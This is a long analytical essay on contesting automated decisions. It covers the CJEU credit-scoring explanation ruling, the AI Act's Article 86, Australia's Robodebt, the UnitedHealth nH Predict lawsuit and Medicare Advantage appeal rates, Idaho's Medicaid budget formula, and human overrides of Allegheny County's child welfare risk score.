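The agency could truthfully write to her, "Without the unpaid bill, you would have been accepted." If the bill belongs to the previous tenant, she would then know which record to dispute, even without seeing the formula.

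But the agency could just as truthfully have told her that she would have been accepted after three years at her address, or with a different postcode. The agency chooses which explanation to give, and if it wants to avoid complaints it will choose the bill, because that sounds like her own fault. Now suppose that most people in her district belong to one ethnic minority. The postcode lowers their scores by up to six points each, however reliably they pay, and without that six-point loss she would have got the contract. The letter about the bill is accurate, but it omits the postcode's effect, which is what a discrimination lawyer would most want to know.

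Under the judgment, the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, so a letter that mentions only the bill is probably inadequate. But she could learn that her postcode was an input without learning that it was decisive. A better letter would give a counterfactual for every item, as the table does.

Even the better letter can mislead. If the phone company had required 60 points, the applicant would have needed 11 more. No single change in the table adds that many, but any two together do. A test that changed one item at a time would then suggest that her postcode made no difference. Testing combinations solves this in a small model, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs that could each take one other value give 1,023 combinations, too many to list in a letter.

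Counterfactuals also describe the model as it was on the day of the refusal. If the applicant waits two years to build up time at her address, the agency may have changed the points by then.

### Showing a trade secret to one trusted body

The CJEU held that a company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court if it believes a proper explanation would expose its trade secrets or other people's data. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, because the interests have to be weighed case by case and a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. The weighing should not leave the person with no information at all.

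This lets one trusted body inspect the material without making it public. The staff of a data protection authority have a duty of professional secrecy, even after they leave, so competitors should learn nothing. In the invented case, an official with the full points table would quickly spot the postcode deduction. She could also recalculate the applicant's score and compare it with the one the phone company received, which is the check CK needed.

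The official also has to understand the material. A points table is easy to understand, but the Vienna court needed an expert even to decide what CK should receive, and a large machine-learning model would be much harder to read. The applicant cannot argue about material she has never seen, so she depends on the official to think of the right objection. In lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, an EU directive lets courts restrict who sees the documents but requires them to give access to at least one person from each side, along with the lawyers. The CJEU did not guarantee CK anything similar.

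It is also so slow that few people would keep going over a €10 phone contract, as CK did. She got her final ruling in October 2019 and the CJEU's answer more than five years later, in February 2025, and her case then had to go back to Vienna.

### What the Austrian authority told credit agencies

Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), announced that it would immediately apply the ruling in its proceedings. It did so in a letter that it asked the financial services trade association to pass on to credit agencies. The authority expects a high standard of explanation, which has to address the individual's own case. A general description of how scoring works will probably not be enough. The authority mentioned counterfactuals as one kind of information companies could give.

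The letter also warned companies that invoke trade secrets to be ready to hand the material over. The authority can fine a company that fails to give a person the required information or refuses to cooperate with an investigation. A fine is possible if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise that it was breaking the GDPR. Management need not have known about the specific act.

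This gives the judgment some force beyond CK's case, because credit agencies now know what the regulator will ask for. But the Datenschutzbehörde gave no example of an explanation it would accept, and "specific to the individual" could mean anything from one sentence about a bill to the whole table above.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, adds a separate right to ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of most of the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

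Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it is useful where the GDPR right does not apply. If a bank employee really weighs a credit score against other evidence, the applicant may have no GDPR right to learn the logic behind the score, but she could still ask the bank what part the score played in the decision. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters only to people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

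The SCHUFA case illustrates a weakness in Article 86. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, which in a credit case is normally the lender. A bank can tell an applicant that it refused her because her score was below its limit and her income was irregular, but it generally cannot explain why the agency gave her that score. Article 86 does not require the agency to tell her.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with some exceptions, and Article 86 is not listed among them. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An applicant could argue that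 Annex III already names the systems, and a bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until a court settles this, a refused applicant is safer relying on the GDPR wherever she can.

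## Robodebt and Medicare Advantage: appeals that succeed without correcting the system

A refused applicant who gets a proper explanation, contests the refusal and wins has corrected one decision. Her win helps other people if the organisation also reopens all similar past decisions and changes the system, rather than correcting only her record or decision.

A correction at one of these four levels does not necessarily lead to a correction at the next. Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, kept producing false debts for about three years after tribunals began ruling against its method, which was simple enough for anyone to check with a pocket calculator. In the United States, private insurers reverse most denials of care when patients appeal, but most patients never appeal, and outsiders can rarely tell what part software played.

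### How Robodebt turned a correct income into a false debt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) designed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme began in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023.

The scheme relied on income averaging. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office data gave only a total for the year. The software divided this total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. If the person had received too much benefit for those earnings, the software issued a debt notice.

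Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above A$200 in that fortnight (these rates are invented). A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims the benefit from January to June, and correctly reports no earnings.

| Per fortnight | July–December, working | January–June, on benefit |
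|---|---|---|
| Her actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | Not claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$100 |

The averaged income is A$800 above the threshold, so the calculation takes A$400 off each payment. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of A$5,200 that she does not owe.

Every record in this example is correct. The tax office has the right annual income and the department has the right fortnightly reports, so she could inspect her whole file without finding anything to correct. The error is in the averaging rule, which works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight but fails for people who move in and out of work. Those people are also the most likely to need an unemployment benefit.

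A recipient could defeat the debt with payslips if she still had them. The scheme started in 2015 and reached back to 2010, so she could need payslips that were five years old. Some people could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. It adds that the government sometimes passed the debts to private collectors, who had incentives to mention the enforcement measures the government could use.

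### Why losing at the tribunal changed nothing

People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed government decisions. The minister Bill Shorten later told parliament that, from 2016, the AAT made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for income averaging (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

DHS neither appealed to the AAT's second tier to defend averaging nor accepted the rulings against it and stopped. The Royal Commission found that after the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled against averaging in 2017, DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, an appeal would have made the cases public. By not appealing, the government avoided bad publicity about what the rulings said and how many there were.

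When the department lost at the first tier, it therefore gave up only one debt and kept all the others. An appeal risked a public ruling against the whole scheme, so anyone who believed in averaging but doubted that it was legal had a good reason to accept the loss.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read an important AAT decision. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, although the staff had other work. Recording the tribunal's reason for each case the government lost in a spreadsheet would have shown that income averaging kept recurring, without anyone having to read all 13,000 decisions.

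The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government then announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. By the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The New Daily reports that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts, and that the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

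### What the Royal Commission found

Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", SBS reported. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

In 2014, before any software ran, legal advice said that income averaging would not be lawful. According to LSJ, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, told DHS in early 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and the Royal Commission found it misleading.

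In its reply, the Australian Government acknowledged that the institutional checks that should have stopped the scheme failed long before the Federal Court ruled. It accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Holmes wanted a body with power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Several of her recommendations aimed to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal rulings. She advised against a compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and suggested higher welfare payments instead.

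Robodebt suggests that institutions can fail to control a system even when they can read it. Rudin's argument for simple models is still a good one, and the simplicity of averaging did help in individual cases, where a tribunal member could see the flaw without hiring an expert or asking a vendor for source code. But officials had legal advice about the flaw before the scheme began, so explaining the method further would not have told them anything they needed to know. They lacked an obligation to act on what the tribunals had found.

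### The allegations about nH Predict

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage, which had 33 million members in 2024. Nearly all members need prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the care before it will cover it.

Patients often go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. The patient's insurer decides whether to cover this care and for how long. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, built nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

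*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, sets out the allegations. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and in November 2023 his estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They claim that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, and that it knew patients who appealed won about 90% of the time but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The "90% error rate" often quoted on social media is the lawsuit's figure for reversals among patients who appealed, so it does not show what share of all denials were wrong.

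The health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, employees had very little room to exercise the judgement expected of them.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that nH Predict is a guide that helps inform families and care providers about the help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company says it bases coverage decisions on federal criteria and the member's plan terms, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

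No court has yet found that nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let the breach-of-contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the contract claims depend on whether they did. As in the Uber cases, the court can decide this without judging the model's accuracy.

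The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, its intended benefits and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board, and others on the savings it expected on this type of care when it bought naviHealth and on how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. It can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The magistrate judge left the company's main defence, that the tool does not make coverage decisions, for a later stage.

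This seems a sensible boundary. The source code might explain a prediction of 17 days. It would not show whether an employee could approve 25 days without getting into trouble, but the staff records might.

The plaintiffs want to represent other UnitedHealth members as a class, but the court had not certified the class when it last changed the timetable. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September records that the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence.

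*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that every class member overpaid for insurance, because members paid for a review process they did not get. On this theory, the court could award money to the whole class without working out which denials were wrong. UnitedHealth replies with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. That defence could decide whether the case helps anyone besides the named plaintiffs. The plaintiffs cite an earlier Minnesota ruling that the doctrine did not protect a practice the company had never disclosed to the regulator.

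### How many patients appeal, and how many win

The broadest figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. That is roughly 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

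KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025, the latest year with figures, six large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the denials that patients appealed. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the reversal rate has not necessarily fallen.

The pattern is more extreme for nursing facilities. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, 2026) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of denied admissions, and insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. So of every 100 denials, about 17 were overturned on appeal and 82 were never appealed. Some of those 82 were probably wrong, but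 nobody can say how many, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. naviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials that were appealed.

*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials. KFF notes that high reversal rates can also result from missing paperwork that the doctor later supplies. An insurer that reverses itself nearly every time should be able to find out why by comparing the files it had at denial with those it had on appeal. If paperwork was missing, it could ask for it before denying the request.

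These figures cannot show how many denials AI caused, and most Medicare Advantage denials cannot be traced to AI. Insurers do not have to report their reasons for denying care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public prior authorization data short on insight*. A bill in Congress would make them report how many requests they decide with the help of technology, but it has not passed. The inspector general's figures are also for admissions to nursing facilities, whereas Lokken's insurer cut short a stay it had already approved. This difference may partly explain why the lawsuit's appeal rate of 0.2% is so far below the official rates.

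Some of naviHealth's own figures show how easily nH Predict could be blamed for denials it did not produce. The company's denial rates were far higher for long-term acute care hospitals (73%) and inpatient rehabilitation facilities (68%) than for nursing facilities. Yet the Minnesota court accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals or rehabilitation facilities. Something else must have produced those denials, perhaps strict criteria or pressure on staff.

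The March order also cites a 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is a better reason for suspicion because it compares the same insurer before and after the change. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the software, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

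### Idaho, where a court reached the formula

In Idaho, however, a court ordered the state to correct its system. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, helps adults with developmental disabilities there to live at home instead of in an institution. Idaho used a formula to set each person's budget, and it cut many of the budgets sharply. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the participants, the state then refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

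The US District Court for the District of Idaho ordered the state to stop cutting participants' assistance budgets and to make its budget formula public, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* reports that a judge later extended the order to every participant, which restored more than $16 million in assistance. The judge objected that the notices listed factors that might have affected a person's budget without identifying the ones that had. In March 2016 the district court found the budget tool so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated participants' constitutional right to due process, meaning fair treatment by the state.

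Unlike Robodebt's early challengers, the plaintiffs sued as a class of all participants and applicants, claimed on constitutional grounds that the formula itself was defective, and had a judge with power to order the state to replace it. Because they sued as a class, the state could not end the case by restoring one person's budget.

Replacing it has proved much harder. Idaho agreed to develop a new system in a 2016 settlement, but ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that it has yet to implement a fair one, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. Secrecy also became a problem again with the new assessment tool. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) describes a dispute over the tool's user manual, which participants needed to check whether an assessor had used the tool properly. The judge told the parties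 to agree with the tool's creator on conditions for disclosing the manual. If they could not, one option was to provide independent assessors who had access to it. Idaho could have avoided this dispute by making disclosure a condition of the purchase, which Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends for all government contracts of this kind.

### What would carry an error upward

The three cases stopped at different levels.

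| Level | Robodebt | Medicare Advantage | Idaho Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Correct records could still produce a false debt | Missing paperwork explains an unknown share of denials | Participants needed the new tool's manual to check an assessment |
| Decision | Tribunals ruled for individuals from 2016 | Insurers reverse most denials that patients appeal | The court found the notices inadequate |
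| Similar past decisions | A settlement in 2020 | No certified class in the UnitedHealth case by September 2026 | An order restored over $16 million across the programme |
| System | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 | No court has ordered a change to nH Predict | The court struck down the formula in 2016, but a fair replacement is still missing, according to the ACLU |

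Treating rulings as precedent would have been the easiest way to stop Robodebt. If the law had required DHS either to appeal against a ruling on averaging or to apply it to everyone, the department would have had to defend its method in public to continue after Carney's decisions.

Medicare Advantage has a similar gap. If an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, but if it reverses the denial, the case ends. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider appeals more carefully, which helps the patients who appeal. But an insurer can also keep its weakest denials from the independent reviewer by reversing them first.

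Group claims avoid this problem because the defendant cannot settle with one person and carry on. They work best when one rule produced every decision, as in Robodebt. The more a company can show that employees judged each case individually, the harder it is to treat the cases as a class, because they have less in common. This gives insurers a reason besides the contracts to emphasise their doctors' role. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members of another insurer, Cigna, have asked a Californian court to certify a class of 3 million people over the insurer's automated denials.

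Mandatory reporting lets a regulator see a pattern before anyone sues. Since March 2026 Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish their reversal rates, but only as percentages for all medical services combined, so an insurer could reverse almost all of its nursing facility denials without this showing in its published rate. The inspector general found the pattern only by looking at nursing facilities separately. He recommends that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it, and deal with whatever is going wrong in the first reviews. CMS has neither clearly accepted nor rejected the second recommendation. It has started a voluntary pilot to collect more detailed data, and the government plans to make such reporting mandatory from 2027.

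CMS already has a rule it could enforce with better data. InsuranceNewsNet's *CMS: MA insurers can't use algorithms to deny care* reports that CMS guidance lets insurers use an algorithm to assist a decision, but requires them to base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. With access to both naviHealth's predictions and the dates when coverage ended, a regulator could check how often they matched.

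Automatic re-review would go furthest. Once tribunals or reviewers had reversed a set number of decisions for the same reason, the organisation would have to reopen every other decision that might contain the same error, whether or not the person affected had complained. Car makers have a comparable duty in a recall, which covers every affected vehicle. For Robodebt this would have been fairly easy, since DHS could have searched for every debt that rested on averaging alone. Re-review is harder for medical care and often comes too late. A patient who went home without rehabilitation two years ago cannot make up the missed weeks, although a family that paid for care itself could get a refund.

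Re-review could also backfire if reversals on appeal triggered it, because an insurer would then have a reason to fight appeals it now concedes, to avoid reopening thousands of cases. The automatic independent review in Medicare Advantage would limit this, but patients would wait longer for care. A regulator could avoid the problem by instead requiring re-review based on an independent check of randomly chosen denials, including ones nobody appealed, so that resisting appeals would not help the insurer avoid it.

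A random check would also help CMS assess whether insurers' algorithms "self-correct" when an appeal reverses a denial, as members of the House of Representatives asked it to do in 2023 (American Hospital Association, 2023). A model that learns only from appeals would learn from about one denial in nine. Unless someone checked the rest, it would treat every wrongful denial that the patient did not appeal as correct.

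## Allegheny County's child welfare score: staff who can override a prediction

An override can stop a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it, whereas a successful appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, too late for a family that an investigator has already visited. Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate. They can reject its recommendations. Early on, a technical fault gave some reports the wrong score. Researchers later found that staff had often not gone along with these errors, although people in many other settings follow bad automated advice.

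### How a phone call becomes a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse, whatever the score. The score can affect the decision only for the other reports, mostly of neglect, where staff choose whether to send an investigator. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

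A call screener writes down the allegation, looks the family up in the county's records and then runs the tool. The first version used more than 100 facts about each child and the adults around them, from records including child welfare, jail and mental health. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and turns the total into a probability. For each child, it estimated the chance that a judge would order the child removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance that the child would be reported again within two years if the county did not.

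The tool then converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20 by dividing past cases into twenty equal groups, so a child who scored 20 was in the riskiest twentieth. Staff saw only the highest score among the children on the report, so a family with many children had more chances of a high score.

A second version replaced the original in November 2018. It predicts only removal from home, partly because the county found that repeat reports were a poor guide to serious abuse. If you pick one child who later entered care and one who did not, the new version scores the first child higher about 76% of the time, compared with 70% for the original and 50% for random guessing.

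Both versions predict a court's decision to remove a child, which is different from harm to the child. The county argues that the outcome is reasonably independent of its staff because a judge decides after hearing lawyers for all sides. That is only partly convincing, since the judge relies on evidence that county investigators collect. A check against hospital records is more persuasive. Children who scored 20 had a 0.65% rate of hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% for children who scored 1.

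An expert with the factors and weights could recalculate any score by hand, but the people using the tool could not. In an early 2017 survey, 89% of screeners said they understood the data behind the score. Yet screeners whom researchers later interviewed did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Some had rerun the tool with slightly different data to work out what changed the score.

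### When a supervisor has to approve

The first version labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's removal score was 18 or higher. Despite the name, supervisors could decline to investigate if they gave a written reason, which the county kept and reviewed. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff investigated 61% of the reports with this label and 31% of those in the lowest category.

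Under the rules the county described in 2024, if a report scores 18 to 20 and involves at least one child under 16, the software displays "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and sets the decision to "investigate". If a report scores 1 to 12 and every child is aged seven or older, the software displays "low-risk protocol" and sets the decision to "do not investigate". Supervisors can change either default, and the county says they do so regularly. For all other reports, the screener sees the number and no default applies.

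The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so a high score can't influence what the investigator finds in the home. Withholding the score also gave researchers an independent check on the hotline's choices.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, traced the fault mainly to database queries that wrongly returned zero, so the score could leave out part of a family's history. The researchers calculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the one staff saw. It would be unethical to show staff wrong scores on purpose in cases involving real children, so the accident was a rare chance to study staff under real conditions.

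They used data up to December 2017 and excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports for which staff had seen a score and could choose whether to investigate.

The tool changed which reports staff investigated. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the reports it labelled mandatory, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

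| Reports, by what staff saw on the screen | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11–15 | About 30% |
| All "mandatory" labels | 66% |
| "Mandatory" labels that appeared only because of the fault | 57% |

Staff coped well with scores that were too low. They investigated reports that should have had a mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings suggest these were good decisions, since they opened a case for more than half of the families they visited from the first row of the table but only 15% of those from the second.

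The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff still investigated 57% of the reports labelled mandatory only because of the fault. Nobody knows what share they would have investigated without the label. If that share was close to the overall rate of 45%, the fault led staff to investigate quite a few families needlessly. Below the top range, staff investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports correctly given the same score.

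Staff may also not have noticed that some scores were wrong. If they mostly decided from the call and the family's records, their choices would match the correct score better than the faulty one, because the correct score came from the same records. That would still protect children from a broken tool, but staff would be partly ignoring the tool rather than checking it. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, so the results are weak evidence of how staff would handle a failure that made every score useless.

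Later research makes this explanation more plausible. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and had no information about the family's present situation. They rarely changed a decision to match the score.

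In the 2017 survey, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. A good override corrected the decision about one family but didn't fix the tool, just as successful appeals against Robodebt left the fault in that system. The county has since added a way for staff to report scores that look wrong.

### Did staff discretion reduce racial disparities?

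The tool does not use race, but it uses records that correlate with race, such as jail bookings. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children and 39% of white children received a score of 15 or more.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere compared staff decisions with what the tool would have done by itself. In April 2022 the county told them that their data contained errors, including identity numbers that could belong to more than one child, and sent a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the new results. The first three rows below are the researchers' figures, and the last is calculated from their counts under a stricter rule.

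| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating every high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" scores | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 points. That figure depends on the hypothetical rule in the third row, under which the county would investigate 58% of all children, far more than staff did. The stricter rule in the fourth row produces a smaller disparity, but still a larger one than the staff's decisions did. Staff therefore seem to have reduced the disparity, but the 10.8-point estimate is much less reliable.

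*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan 2023) objects that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to run without people. The paper instead compares staff who had the tool with staff who did not, using reports from 2010 to 2020. It finds that the tool narrowed the Black–white gap in investigations by 19%. Among children with the same score, the gap shrank by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%. The gap in removals from home after an investigation fell by about 3 percentage points, or 70%. For removals, the paper also checks the trend against reports that the county must investigate by law, which the tool could not have affected.

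Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this and say that the county did not commission the analysis. An independent replication would still be stronger evidence.

Both results can be true. Staff decisions may have been less unequal than the tool's would have been alone, and still have become slightly less unequal once staff had the tool. The size of that change is uncertain, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in either direction. A stronger design gives staff the score in some cases and withholds it in others. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of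 relying on a stereotype.

It is still unknown whether the tool or the staff predict better. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it. In the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew their claim.

Fears about racial bias helped end similar projects elsewhere. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon stopped using its algorithm and California abandoned its plans for one. Allegheny County has kept its tool, and an undated web page from its Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as in current use. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article by a group that campaigns against such scores, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings.

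### Overseers who did worse

Ben Green's 2022 review covered 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the required oversight. They rely on algorithms too much or too little and are bad at judging whether a particular prediction is accurate. He also warned that a human overseer can make a faulty system look acceptable and then take the blame when it fails.

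In 2025 the EU's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The task was simulated, so these professionals had less at stake than a supervisor deciding about a real child.

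Discretion can also introduce bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Racial disparities grew after the state introduced the scores.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions that organisations tend to make about human oversight, including the six below, each with an example of how it failed. The last column adds what happened in Allegheny.

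| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | New definitions of mental health diagnoses distorted some of the tool's inputs |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks | The tool gives no score if it has only basic demographic data, as in about 10% of reports in 2017 |
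| Automation does not affect human judgement | Radiologists did worse when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions | Staff investigated more high-risk reports once they had the tool |
| If a human supervises, the decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score | Supervisors rejected over a third of "mandatory" labels |
| The human has authority to disagree | Outside advisers could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 | Supervisors can disagree if they give a written reason |
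| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override the aircraft's software | The result on accuracy reversed with new data |

The fourth row is close to the question in the Uber cases, where judges wanted evidence that human reviewers had influenced the outcome. Allegheny could easily provide that evidence.

### Why the hotline may have been different

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that screeners could still see the family's records. When the tool wrongly counted a family's past contacts with child welfare as zero, screeners could easily look up the correct number. But access to the evidence cannot be the whole explanation. In the EDPS's example, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They could see every image, yet wrong suggestions still made them significantly less accurate, regardless of experience.

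Unlike the radiologists, who judged the same image as the AI system, the screeners had heard a phone call that the first version of the tool did not use. Information that the system lacks gives a person a reason to disagree with it. The county reduced this advantage by including the current allegation in the second version. Screeners had asked for the change, and the county agreed because it gave them more confidence in the score. The score and the screener's view now rest on more of the same facts, so their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

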